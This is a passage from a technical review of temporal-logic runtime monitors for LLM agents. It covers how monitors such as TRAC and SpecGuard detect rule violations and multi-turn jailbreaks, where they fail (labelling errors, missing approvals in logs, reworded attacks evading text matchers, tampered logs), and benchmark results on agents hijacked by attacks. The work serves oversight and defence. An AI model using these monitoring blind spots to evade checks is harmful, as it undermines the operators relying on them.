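To limit the damage from a wrong label, a variant of TRAC restarts from the original formula after every verdict, but this also erases the monitor's record of earlier steps. In the example, the monitor would restart after the customer agreed and then count a refund at the next step as a violation. The restart is harmless only if `agreed` means "the customer has agreed at some point" and stays true.

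### Judges against labellers

The main experiment used the restarting variant in three simulated environments. Several language model agents received a task and a list of rules, which they sometimes broke.

| Environment | Task | Rules | Example of a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPC-Trucks, a planning problem | deliver 20 packages with one truck | 27 | deliver package 2 before package 1 |
| TextWorld, a text game | cook a meal | 4 | after taking an item, examine it in the next step |
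| ScienceWorld, a text game | measure a temperature | 5 | measure substance B before putting it in a box |

Alamdari and colleagues then compared methods for finding the violations in the agents' logs. In one, a language model judge read the log and the rules in English. A second judge also received examples of compliance and violation for each rule, and a third received those examples and the propositions that were true at each step. The other method was TRAC with a language model as the labeller. They scored each method over 40 runs by its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of reported violations that were real) and recall (the share of real violations that were found).

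TRAC had the highest F1 scores. Even with a small labeller, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, it outperformed the largest models used as judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper plots the scores but doesn't print them, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the gaps. Giving the judges the true propositions, so that they no longer had to recognise the events themselves, did not reliably improve their scores. This is the best evidence that their main difficulty was combining events over time.

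The comparison somewhat favours TRAC. The correct answers came from TRAC itself, run with perfect labels, so TRAC could lose points only through labelling errors. A judge also lost points whenever it read an English rule differently from the formula. People translated the rules of the two text games into LTL by hand.

The paper's appendix reports how accurate the labels were:

| Labeller | IPC-Trucks | TextWorld | ScienceWorld |
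|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Alamdari and colleagues call the models "highly effective" labellers. That fits the results in the two text games, but in IPC-Trucks more than one label in five was wrong. Model size made almost no difference there, which suggests that the errors were not due to a lack of model ability. The labelling prompt asks whether an action satisfies a proposition, but several of the truck rules depend on whether a storage area is free, and an action such as "load package 3 into area 2" does not contain that information. If this is the explanation, ordinary code that tracks the truck's state would do better than a stronger model.

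These accuracies also cannot be used directly to calculate false approvals. They do not distinguish propositions wrongly labelled true from those wrongly labelled false, and where most propositions are false at most steps, a labeller that always answered "false" would score well.

### Rules that span many steps

A separate set of tests removed the labelling problem. Alamdari and colleagues generated random sequences of sentences such as "Step 5: Observed a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer" and asked models whether each sequence satisfied a rule. Half of the sequences did, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The simple rule required A to happen and B to happen at some later step, `F(A ∧ X F B)`. The complex rule was a tree of alternatives with 16 paths, each a series of events in a fixed order.

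With the simple rule, the distance between A and B ranged from 1 to 1,000 steps. Smaller models started to lose accuracy at a distance of about ten steps and fell to nearly random guessing, while frontier models stayed accurate. With the complex rule, frontier models lost accuracy too. The pattern was similar when the models had to judge up to 20 rules at once, or when each step described more objects. Rewording the rule did not reliably help, even when the prompt included the LTL formula.

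The tests do not isolate every cause. The sequences became longer as the distance between events grew, so length alone may explain part of the decline. In the test with several complex rules, the distance between events also changed with the number of rules. It was about 23 steps with one rule, 117 with five and 40 with twenty.

The newest models named in the study, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025. Later models are much stronger, so the study's results are not a good guide to how well a current model would judge these rules. The judges also had no tools. A current model that can run code could write a short monitor for the rule and apply it to the log, which would divide the work as TRAC does. Alamdari and colleagues suggest, as future work, having language models write monitors.

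### From text games to conversations

Labelling is harder in customer conversations than in text games or sequences of random attributes. A TextWorld action such as "take knife" is nearly a label already, and the random sequences were designed to make labelling trivial. Customers hint, change their minds and agree only conditionally.

On the other hand, the temporal reasoning is often easier. Most of the deployed agents in Pan and colleagues' survey took at most ten steps before a human intervened, and real events give clues about one another that random animals and shapes do not. In a short chat with three rules, a judge might make few temporal mistakes, and most of the remaining errors would be misreadings, which adding logic does not remove.

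A judge also has an advantage over the monitor when a supervisor writes "to be clear, I never approved this", because it can reinterpret an earlier message. After the monitor has set `once approved` to true, it cannot account for the correction unless the rule includes a proposition for withdrawn approvals.

*SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for jailbreaks, attempts to talk a model into giving harmful help, that unfold over several messages in a conversation. The monitor divides the judgement into 15 narrow propositions, including whether the user pursues a harmful objective, whether the user asks for steps to carry it out, whether the reply gives procedural detail, and whether the reply effectively refuses. It avoids a broad proposition such as "the reply was harmful", because the labeller would then have to make the whole decision and the temporal rule would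 only repeat the result.

In place of a language model, 52 fixed text matchers look for evidence in Chinese and English, and further code combines what they find. Ten LTLf rules then define the forbidden patterns. One of them is

`F(harmful_objective ∧ X(continuation ∧ assistance))`

The rule matches when a user states a harmful objective, asks the model to continue in the next turn, and receives substantive help. `assistance` combines several propositions about the reply. Every rule requires evidence from the model's reply, so one false label about the user cannot trigger an alarm alone.

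Li and colleagues tested SpecGuard on 10,075 dialogues from three benchmarks. The comparison column gives the best result from four guard models, which classified each turn separately.

| Benchmark | SpecGuard F1 | Same-turn rules only, F1 | Best guard model F1 | SpecGuard false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 0.981 | 0.975 | 0.759 | 2.8% |
| SafeDialBench, English | 0.942 | 0.899 | 0.652 | 10.7% |
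| SafeMTData, English | 0.939 | 0.877 | 0.717 | 3.6% |

The rules that look at a single turn account for most of SpecGuard's lead over the guard models, so that lead comes mainly from its labels and how it combines them within a turn, and only partly from temporal logic. Adding the rules that span two turns helps more in English, where SpecGuard then found 172 more violations in SafeDialBench with only 14 more false alarms.

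The false alarm rates could be a problem in deployment. If one conversation in 1,000 were a jailbreak, a monitor with the English SafeDialBench figures would raise about 110 false alarms for every real attack it caught. Ordinary conversations would probably trigger fewer alarms than the harmless dialogues in a safety benchmark, but most alarms could still be false. The benchmarks also consist of recorded dialogues, so they do not measure how well fixed text matchers detect attacks that someone has reworded to avoid them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that publishing the rules could help attackers evade them.

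They prove that their automata accept exactly the traces that satisfy the rules, and note that the proof does not assume error-free labels. The proof starts from the propositions, so it holds whether or not they describe the conversation correctly. TRAC's theorem also covers the conversation, so it has to assume perfect labels.

TemporalGuard, by Cohen and colleagues, also monitors conversations. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), it uses a past-time temporal logic, so its rules refer only to the conversation so far. Such a rule is either satisfied or violated at every message, never undecided. But with an operator such as "once", a labelling error still carries over to later checks for the rest of the session.

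### Keeping the uncertainty in the logic

In ordinary LTL, a labeller must output "true" or "false" whether it is 60% or 99% sure of an approval. Researchers have tried to pass this uncertainty to the monitor instead.

Herd, Kelly and Stolle, in *Temporal Monitoring of Agent Beliefs Under Uncertainty with Subjective LTL*, replace each proposition with an opinion made up of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. An opinion also has a base rate, the probability assumed before any evidence. One way to construct an opinion is to count r observations for the proposition and s against it:

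`b = r/(r+s+2)`, `d = s/(r+s+2)`, `u = 2/(r+s+2)`

Three observations for a proposition and one against it give a belief of 0.50, a disbelief of 0.17 and an uncertainty of 0.33. The temporal operators "eventually" and "always" then combine these opinions over time. The monitor reports a verdict when the result crosses a threshold, so a single wrong label no longer decides the verdict.

This suits a condition that persists, such as an obstacle in front of a car, better than a single event. With the formula above and a threshold of 0.8, belief reaches the threshold only after eight observations in favour and none against. A supervisor approves a refund only once, so the monitor would miss a real approval unless the labeller could assign high belief after one message. But then a confident mistake would count as heavily as a correct label.

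Subjective LTL also lacks the "until" operator, and its formulas have no single fixed meaning because the user has to choose how to combine the evidence. In one of Herd and colleagues' examples, an agent's belief that a situation is safe drops briefly and then recovers. "Always safe" holds under two ways of combining the evidence but not under a third. They tested the method only on synthetic sequences of 80 steps, so it is unclear how it would perform on a real labeller's output.

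*Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025), a vision paper without experiments, points to several other approaches. One is probabilistic monitoring, which estimates how likely a violation is. *ProbGuard* (2025), for instance, learns a model of the agent's behaviour from past traces and raises an alert when the probability of staying safe falls too low. The monitor no longer proves that a particular session broke a rule, so the operator has to decide what to do about a session with, say, a 20% risk.

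Conformal prediction uses examples with known answers to set a threshold that keeps the average error rate below a chosen level. The guarantee holds for new cases that resemble the examples, and an attacker's messages may not. If the guarantee covers single steps, errors can accumulate over a session. A 1% error rate per step permits a 39% risk of at least one error in 50 independent steps. Lowering the rate to 0.02% per step requires at least about 5,000 correctly labelled examples. Calibrating on whole sessions avoids this problem but requires labelling whole sessions.

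Monitors for imperfect information allow a label to be "unknown" and give a verdict only if every possible value of that label would lead to the same verdict. If it is unclear whether the supervisor approved order 1182, the monitor gives no verdict on a refund for that order. This avoids a false guarantee, but a gate must still allow or block the refund.

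## Do agent logs record what temporal rules need?

Widely used public collections of agent runs record tool calls but hardly any approvals and no clock times. When a log omits approvals, the rule "no refund before approval" flags every refund, so temporal logic adds nothing to a list of risky actions. This is mostly an engineering gap, because the program that runs an agent already handles most of the missing facts and could log them. Extra log fields do not solve the separate problem of detecting harms that lie only in the meaning of a text.

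### When two histories look the same

A monitor works from a partial view of what happened. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, gives a condition for when that view is good enough. The paper presents AgenticRV, software that connects monitors to agents. Write τ for a history, obs(τ) for the part of it that reaches the monitor, and b(τ) for the correct verdict. The view is sufficient for a rule if, for any two histories τ and τ′ that can occur,

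`obs(τ) = obs(τ′)` implies `b(τ) = b(τ′)`

An exact monitor exists if and only if all histories that produce the same view require the same verdict. If two histories with the same view require different verdicts, any monitor gives the same answer for both and is wrong about one of them. If the condition holds, each view has a single correct verdict, and the monitor can return it.

The refund shop's first approval rule fails this test:

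| | What happened | What reaches the monitor | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| History 1 | supervisor approves a refund on order 1182; agent refunds order 1182 | `approved`, then `refund` | no violation |
| History 2 | supervisor approves a refund on order 1182; agent refunds order 2044 | `approved`, then `refund` | violation |

The order numbers are gone before the monitor runs, so neither a better formula nor a faster algorithm can fix the problem. Blocking every doubtful refund would prevent improper ones but also stop the legitimate refund in history 1. The shop has to either pass the order number to the monitor or run a separate monitor for each order.

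Ferrando tested the same situation with an agent that handles computer incidents and may report on an incident only after getting approval for that incident. The agent obtained approvals in one piece of software and sent its reports through another. There were eight requests to send a report, six of them unsafe. When the monitors received events from both places, with the incident's identifier attached, they blocked the six and allowed the other two. Without the identifier, one unsafe report went out on the strength of an approval for a different incident. When the approvals did not reach the monitor at all, it blocked both legitimate reports. Eight hand-built requests show how the failure works but not how common it is. (Whether a monitor can also prevent a violation depends on further conditions.)

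Filtering a log can also change a verdict. Suppose a rule allows a refund only if it was approved within the last six recorded steps. If somebody removes order lookups from the log to save space, an approval that was ten steps before the refund may now be only two steps before it, and the refund passes.

Missing entries also cause problems because standard monitors treat a proposition that is absent from the trace as false, as Ferrando and Malvone (2024) point out in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*. If a supervisor approves a refund by phone and nobody logs the call, the monitor treats the refund as unapproved, just as it would if a labeller missed the approval. Ferrando and Malvone replace each proposition with two, one for "known to be true" and one for "known to be false", so that a missing record counts as neither.

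*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends something similar for audits. An auditor may give the verdict "undecidable" and then name the record that would have settled the matter. In one constructed case, a firm has lost an hour of its approval log while moving data. An approval that should be in that hour may have been given and its record lost, so it would be a mistake to report a violation.

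### Adding data and time

Metric first-order temporal logic adds time windows to the operators of first-order temporal logic, so a rule can tie an approval to its order and set a deadline. For example, `O[0,24h] approved(x)` means that somebody approved order x within the last 24 hours.

MonPoly is a program that checks logs against such formulas. *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) illustrates it with a rule that no customer may withdraw more than $10,000 in 30 days. Each log entry has a timestamp, an event name and some values. Alice withdraws $6,000 on day 10 and again on day 30, and MonPoly reports a violation on day 30 with her name and the $12,000 total. Charlie's withdrawals of $2,000 on day 20 and $9,000 on day 60 also total more than $10,000, but they are 40 days apart, so he has not broken the rule.

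MonPoly can check a formula about the future only if the formula has a deadline. For example, it can check "a confirmation follows every refund within 24 hours", reporting the result once the 24 hours have passed, but not "a confirmation eventually follows every refund".

In a project with Google, researchers used MonPoly to check logs with over 26 billion events from a two-year period. Ordinary computer logs can therefore be checked against temporal rules if they contain the events the rules mention.

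### Five rules on recorded runs

Kekatos and colleagues used MonPoly to check whether the logs of language model agents contain those events. They replayed runs already published by three benchmarks and did not run any agents themselves. The benchmarks were AgentDojo, STAC (483 recorded multi-step attacks) and R-Judge (571 agent records labelled safe or unsafe). Their main AgentDojo figures come from runs of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

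Each of their five generic rules requires an approval before a certain type of action. The rule for destructive actions is

`∀a G(destructive(a) → O approved(a))`

A program classified each tool by searching its name for words like "delete" or "transfer", and identified approvals the same way.

| Type of action | Examples | Successful AgentDojo attacks flagged | Benign AgentDojo runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
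| Destructive | delete, cancel | 15.9% | 4.1% |
| Removing a protection | disable, unlock | 0% | 0% |
| Financial | transfer, pay | 26.8% | 13.0% |
| Sending data out | send, share, upload | 27.9% | 10.6% |
| Changing a device or setting | set, execute | 16.2% | 6.5% |
| Any of the five | | 70.1% | 29.3% |

On STAC, the rules flagged the final harmful step in 71.8% of the chains. That looks respectable until one asks what the monitor was detecting. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o contained an approval, so `O approved(a)` was false at every step, and the formula above simplifies to

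`∀a G ¬destructive(a)`

The temporal operator "once" no longer makes a difference. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a set of keyword rules would have produced the same verdicts.

This also explains the false alarms. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the five rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 19 of 24 benign runs, because people ask a banking agent to move money. On its travel tasks, where few actions match the five types, they flagged 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of benign runs. Results also varied between models. Across 22 sets of runs without added defences, the rules flagged 48% to 92% of successful attacks and 17% to 35% of benign runs.

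Because there are so many false alarms, Kekatos and colleagues consider the generic rules suitable for choosing which runs a person should review, but not for blocking calls. The 29.3% figure (36 of 123 runs) is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 22% to 38%. It doesn't measure how many tasks a gate would have ruined, because an agent whose call is blocked might ask for permission and carry on, which a replay cannot show.

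In 52.4% of the successful attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call. This figure may overstate how often the rules gave early warning, because a rule that fires on every risky type of action could have fired on something the user had asked for.

The study also shows how one labelling mistake can spread. The word list for approvals originally included "ack", short for "acknowledge", which also occurs in the names of Slack tools such as `invite_user_to_slack`. The program counted 595 calls to such tools as approvals, and each one switched off the rules for the rest of its run. After Kekatos and colleagues corrected this and a related error, detection rose from 61.6% to 70.1%, and the share of benign runs flagged fell from 31.7% to 29.3%.

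### Rules that refer to data

Some of the recorded runs contain enough data for a more precise rule. In the banking tasks, a transfer to somebody who already appears in the account's records is less suspicious than one to a stranger. Kekatos and colleagues therefore replaced the financial rule with

`∀p G(transfer(p) → O known(p))`

where `known(p)` is true when the payee p appears as a sender or recipient in the account data. They did the same for emails, treating a recipient as known if the address had appeared in a directory field of an earlier tool result.

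| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking: any financial action without approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Banking: transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Office tasks: any sending of data without approval | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Office tasks: email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

Here, "once" matters because the same transfer passes or fails depending on what happened earlier. The original financial rule was 1.8 times as likely to fire on a successful attack as on a benign banking run, while the payee rule was 2.9 times as likely. This is a clear improvement, but the payee rule still flags a quarter of benign banking runs, which would annoy customers.

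The fall from 44% to 24% is only five benign runs, from 11 to 6. To strengthen the result, Kekatos and colleagues pooled 700 benign banking runs from many models. The new payee rule changed 75 verdicts, all from "flagged" to "not flagged", and they report this difference as highly significant. But the payee rule can fire only where the financial rule already fires, so no verdict could have changed the other way. The pooled runs also repeat the same tasks with different models. For these reasons, the ratios of 1.8 and 2.9 are more informative than the significance test.

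Recorded history can be untrustworthy, and the study found that it helped to trust only values that the agent had looked up itself.

### What the recorded runs leave out

Kekatos and colleagues counted how many runs in each benchmark contain the facts that a rule about history might need.

| Fact | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| confirmation by the user | 4.6% | 16.4% | 0% |
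| recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| object of the action | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| clock time | none | none | none |
| state before and after the action | none | none | none |
| whether the action can be undone | none | none | none |

None of these runs recorded clock times, so deadlines had to be tested on logs written for the purpose. One test used a rule that data may be exported only if somebody has consented within the last 24 hours. MonPoly accepted an export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export 48 hours after it. The logic can therefore express the rule, but the test doesn't measure how often real agents would break it.

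The logs lack approvals at least partly because users rarely gave any. An AgentDojo run has exactly one user message, which states the task, and then the agent works alone, so the user has no chance to approve anything the agent proposes. STAC's runs have 2.6 user messages on average, and a search of the messages found permission-granting language in 8.1% of them. But only 3 of the 483 runs had it before the harmful step, where it could have changed a rule's verdict.

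For comparison, Kekatos and colleagues searched 1,980 runs of τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail customer service whose runs average seven user messages. Its instructions require the agent to get the user's confirmation before changing any data. About 89% of the runs include a change, and in 52.5% of all runs the user explicitly gave permission first, so permission appears in roughly 59% of the runs that needed it. In the others, the agent may not have asked, or the search may have missed the user's wording. τ-bench contains no attacks, so it can't be used to measure how many an approval rule would catch. Kekatos and colleagues suggest that the most useful new benchmark would combine τ-bench's conversations with AgentDojo's attack labels.

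The same distinction matters for deployed agents. If the refund shop runs its agent overnight with nobody on duty to approve refunds, a rule requiring approval blocks every refund, however detailed the log is. The shop then needs a different rule, such as a limit on the amount or a requirement that the payment go back to the original card.

### Recording the missing facts

Kekatos and colleagues propose that benchmarks record twelve fields for every event. The right-hand column shows how the refund shop might use them.

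| Fields | Possible use in the refund shop |
|---|---|
| `timestamp` | a confirmation follows within 24 hours |
| `actor`, `tool`, `action` | the agent, not a supervisor, issued the refund |
| `object`, `recipient` | the refund concerns order 1182 and goes to its buyer |
| `approval_id` | the refund belongs to one particular approval |
| `session_id` | the payee was already known before today's session |
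| `state_before`, `state_after` | the order's status really changed to "refunded" |
| `source`, `trust_domain` | the account number came from the shop's own database |

The list has no field for the amount. Approval for $20 does not cover $200, so the shop would need to add the amount or store it with the approval. One approval may also lead to several payments. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that an agent can carry out an approved action several times when it retries a task or resumes after a crash. To prevent this, the system that issues approvals has to count how often each one has been used.

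Some products already record part of this information. Cowork, an agent product from the AI company Anthropic, can export an event whenever it decides whether a tool may run, with the time and a session identifier. An administrator has to turn the export on, and current versions omit the tool's arguments unless the administrator asks for them. Without the arguments, a monitor could detect that a refund was allowed but not identify which order it was for, as in the two histories above. Cowork also numbers the events in a session, but the numbering restarts when the session resumes, so sorting by number alone would put some later events before earlier ones.

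One reason to leave arguments out of logs is that they can contain file paths, commands and other private material. Kekatos and colleagues say their fields take few resources to record, and *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. It reports that a program that intercepted each tool call, checked it against policies and wrote a signed record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, far less than a language model takes to answer. But *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) identifies links that show where data came from, which the payee rule depends on, as the most resource-intensive thing to record and search at scale.

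A recorded approval also does not prove that the approval had any effect. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, tested 59 public workflows built with n8n, an automation tool, in which a person can approve or reject an action. In four of them, the action went ahead after the person chose "Reject", and one of these four wrote "Approved" in its status field. In another test, CrewAI, a framework for building agents, never carried out 336 of 672 approved actions when it had to resume work after a pause, although the approvals were still on record. A monitor therefore needs separate events for the decision and the completed action.

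Zhao and colleagues add that the agent's software often writes the record of its approvals. A digital signature protects the entries in a log but does not show that an entry is missing. They cite an experiment in which a tamper-evident log kept by the agent's software exposed none of 28 planted omissions and false entries, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28. They recommend that a second system, such as the mail server or the server that issues approvals, keep its own record.

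Regulation may lead to more logging without ensuring that logs record what temporal rules need. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. Zhao and colleagues note that the Act does not specify which records would be enough to decide whether a particular claim is true. They also examined a draft internet standard for agent identity, whose minimum audit fields include the requested action but not the action's arguments, such as the recipient.

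### Harms in the meaning of a text

None of the twelve fields records whether advice was dangerous. On R-Judge, the five generic rules flagged only 23.6% of the unsafe records and also flagged 16.3% of the safe ones. Most of the unsafe cases involve leaked private information, false statements or bad advice, and their sequence of tool calls looks normal. Kekatos and colleagues estimate that about 29% of the STAC cases also depend on the content of text.

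A log that contains the whole message may well be sufficient under Ferrando's condition, because a threat and a polite reply produce different views. The remaining problem is labeling the message correctly, which a language model cannot do without some errors.

In other cases, the log lacks the fact that makes the text harmful. Suppose a pharmacy's agent recommends ibuprofen to two customers in the same words, and one of them has an allergy that neither the conversation nor the pharmacy's records mention. The two logs are identical but only one recommendation is dangerous, so no monitor can classify both correctly. The pharmacy can fix this case by making the agent ask about allergies and record the answer, but it cannot list in advance every fact about a customer that could make a recommendation harmful.

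## Who writes the specifications, and are they right?

Few people who know a company's rules also know temporal logic, and even people trained in it often get short formulas wrong. Language models can translate rules into formulas, but in tests published in 2026 even the best models got between a sixth and a half of the formulas wrong. Checks catch many of these mistakes, but they can't supply a rule that nobody thought to write. Getting the specification right is therefore a real obstacle, though written instructions to a model have much the same problem, and it is harder to notice there.

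### One sentence, three rules

Suppose the refund shop's manual contains the sentence "Get approval before a refund". An engineer could formalise it in at least three ways:

- No refund until some approval: `((¬refund) U approved) ∨ G ¬refund`
- Approval in the step just before each refund: `G(refund → Y approved)`
- Approval of the same order at any earlier time: `∀x G(refund(x) → O approved(x))`

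Here `Y` is the past operator "previous", so `Y p` is true if there is a previous step and p was true at that step. Two short sessions are enough to tell the three formulas apart.

| Formula | approve A, refund A, refund B | approve A, look up A, refund A |
|---|---|---|
| some approval | satisfied | satisfied |
| approval just before | violated | violated |
| approval of the same order | violated | satisfied |

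Most managers would probably choose the last formula. It rejects the refund on order B, which nobody approved, and allows the agent to look something up between the approval and the refund.

But it also accepts "approve A, refund A, refund A", in which the customer gets the money twice. To stop that, the shop needs the operator "since". `p S q` means that q was true at some step up to now and p has been true at every step after it. The rule then becomes

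`∀x G(refund(x) → Y((¬refund(x)) S approved(x)))`

so each refund needs an approval of that order with no other refund on it in between. If the shop sometimes pays one approved refund in two instalments, this formula is wrong as well. The sentence in the manual does not settle any of this, and an engineer who has never worked in the shop may not know to ask.

### How well people read and write formulas

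Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied how well people understand LTL. Two of them had heard a roboticist introduce the logic with a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed, and wondered how common such mistakes were. First, 90 students on a university logic course wrote questions for one another, which showed where people disagreed. The researchers then put the most revealing questions to three more groups.

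| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students, thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL to English, wrong answers | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English to LTL, wrong answers | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Writing formulas was much harder than reading them. The questions were about simple things, such as a panel with three coloured lights, and the researchers taking part had all used LTL before. But Greenman and colleagues had picked questions that people tended to get wrong, and participants could check only the syntax of their answers. Error rates may well be lower for ordinary rules written with proper tools.

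The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out an "always". For the shop, this could mean writing `G(close → ¬confirmed)` for "after closing a case, the agent sends no more confirmations". That formula forbids a confirmation only at the step where the agent closes the case. The correct version is `G(close → G ¬confirmed)`.

Many people also forgot that `p U q` requires q to happen, a mistake that is easy to make with the shop's lookup rule. About half of the 57 students made it when reading formulas, as did nine of the eleven who thought aloud. Others assumed that a proposition keeps its value until something changes it. Someone who assumes this might expect `approved` to stay true after the supervisor's message, but it is true only at the step where the message arrives.

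Some participants wrote `(G red) U (¬red)`, which Greenman and colleagues mistakenly call unsatisfiable. The formula is true of any trace in which the light is off at the first step, because the left-hand side of "until" then doesn't have to hold.

Reading a single formula is easier than judging whether a specification achieves its purpose. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested how well people make that judgment. Their 62 participants, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, each saw 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a small grid. Each case gave a specification for the blue team in signal temporal logic, which adds numbers and time windows to temporal logic. Participants decided whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, whether some such plan could lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it.

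Participants got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so a participant who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants did lean towards answering "valid", and they usually recognised valid specifications but missed most of those that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants found one winning plan and stopped looking.

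Participants familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when wrong as when right. Participants preferred having the symbols spelled out in English, but this made no measurable difference to their accuracy. That is a problem for any process in which an engineer asks a manager to sign off on a formula by reading an English version of it.

The participants had to make the kind of judgement that approving a rule requires, though capture the flag was new to all of them and a shop manager knows refunds far better than they knew the game. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that claimed people can easily interpret formal specifications, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors.

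### Letting a language model translate

If few people can write the formulas, a language model might write them instead. Two tools from 2023, NL2LTL and nl2spec, were built to do this. NL2LTL relied on predefined formula templates. nl2spec showed users which part of their sentence produced each part of the formula, so they could correct one part without rewriting the rest.

Results in those years were poor. In *End-to-End AI Generated Runtime Verification from Natural Language Specification*, Cohen and Peled (2024) asked models to write formulas with past operators, which suit monitors. They took 30 of the sentences that experts had written for nl2spec and put them into the past tense. Given only a description of the operators, GPT-3.5 got 10% right and often mixed up past and future. A version trained on 570 examples got 30% right. It could translate "the robot was at q5 three steps ago"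 but failed when a sentence combined two such statements.

Models have improved a great deal since then. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, took 15 requirements from seven real software documents and had six models translate each one five times. They judged the 450 formulas by hand, accepting any formula logically equivalent to a correct one.

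Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, built a larger and more artificial test. They generated random formulas, turned them into English with fixed rules, and had language models paraphrase the English, producing 5,900 pairs of English text and formulas. A program then checked whether the formula a model produced from the English was equivalent to the original. They also made a version in which the propositions were coloured regions that a robot could visit.

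| Test | Model | Correct formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb and Ochoa, real requirements | GPT 5.2 | 83% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 81% |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% |
| Bayat and colleagues, random formulas | Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 67% |
| Bayat and colleagues, robot instructions | Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% |

I would not read too much into the difference between 83% and 69%.

The random formulas contained up to 80 symbols and operators nested up to nine deep, which no reasonable policy would, and accuracy fell as the formulas grew more complex. Some of the errors were also due to faulty English paraphrases. When no model could translate a paraphrase, Bayat and colleagues inspected it by hand, and they rewrote 29% of all the paraphrases. This alone raised the average score by about ten points. Newcomb and Ochoa's test is closer to a policy manual, but it has only 15 requirements, so each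 one changes a score by almost seven points.

The robot test also shows that the difficulty now lies in translation, which failed on about half of the instructions. Bayat and colleagues gave a synthesis tool the correctly translated instructions that their software supported. The tool found a controller for 97% of them, and all of these controllers met their specifications.

Length was not what made Newcomb and Ochoa's requirements hard. All 30 attempts at one of the "hard" ones succeeded, because its wording followed the structure of the formula. The worst result was for a rule that permits a manual override except under two special conditions, where only 5 of 30 attempts were right. The shop might have a similar rule, "refunds are allowed except on clearance items". The typical mistake would be to write

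`G(¬clearance → allowed)`

For a clearance item the left-hand side is false, so the implication holds whether or not `allowed` is true, and the formula forbids nothing. To forbid refunds on clearance items, the shop needs `G(clearance → ¬refund)`. Under another requirement, only the person who started a call could talk, and everyone else could only listen. The models often formalised only one of these two conditions, and 8 of 30 attempts were correct.

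Translations can also go wrong when a requirement leaves its timing unstated. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o translated 49 of 112 aerospace requirements correctly. One incorrect translation required an output to change at the moment the system entered a mode, which was not what the requirement meant.

GPT 5.2 produced at least one correct formula in five attempts for 93% of the requirements. But somebody who can read LTL has to identify the correct one, and Newcomb and Ochoa point out that such people are scarce and expensive. As a result, many organisations skip formal analysis or apply it to only a few requirements.

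Models released since these tests are stronger and would probably score higher. But they would still need a clarifying question to determine whether the shop pays refunds in instalments.

### Valid formulas with the wrong meaning

Software can easily check that a formula follows the grammar of LTL, and can force a model to produce only grammatical output, but this is much less effective at making the formula's meaning correct. In *LTLGuard* (2026), such techniques raised the small model Mistral-7B's share of valid formulas from 10% to 93%, but its share of formulas with the right meaning rose only from 7% to 39%.

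*NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) gives a finer breakdown for a specialised translation system. Of its outputs, 93.7% were grammatical, and 86.2% were also satisfiable and non-trivial, meaning that some traces satisfy the formula and others do not. Only 27.8% had the intended meaning. So at least two thirds of the formulas that passed the automatic checks were wrong.

Papers on agent safety often quote another pair of figures, 24.8% and 34.2%, which Dantas and colleagues give as evidence that specification is the bottleneck for safe agents. The figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which tested older models on translation into a different language, PDDL (the Planning Domain Definition Language). A PDDL problem lists some objects, their starting state, and the goal, such as which blocks should be on top of which. It contains no rules about the order of events in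 between.

GPT-4o scored 24.8%, although 96.1% of its answers were grammatical and a planner could solve 94.4%. Gemma 2 27B, an open model that Zuo and colleagues had trained for the task, scored 34.2%. Many of the errors were rather superficial. The models kept declaring types for objects, as textbook examples do, in domains that had no types.

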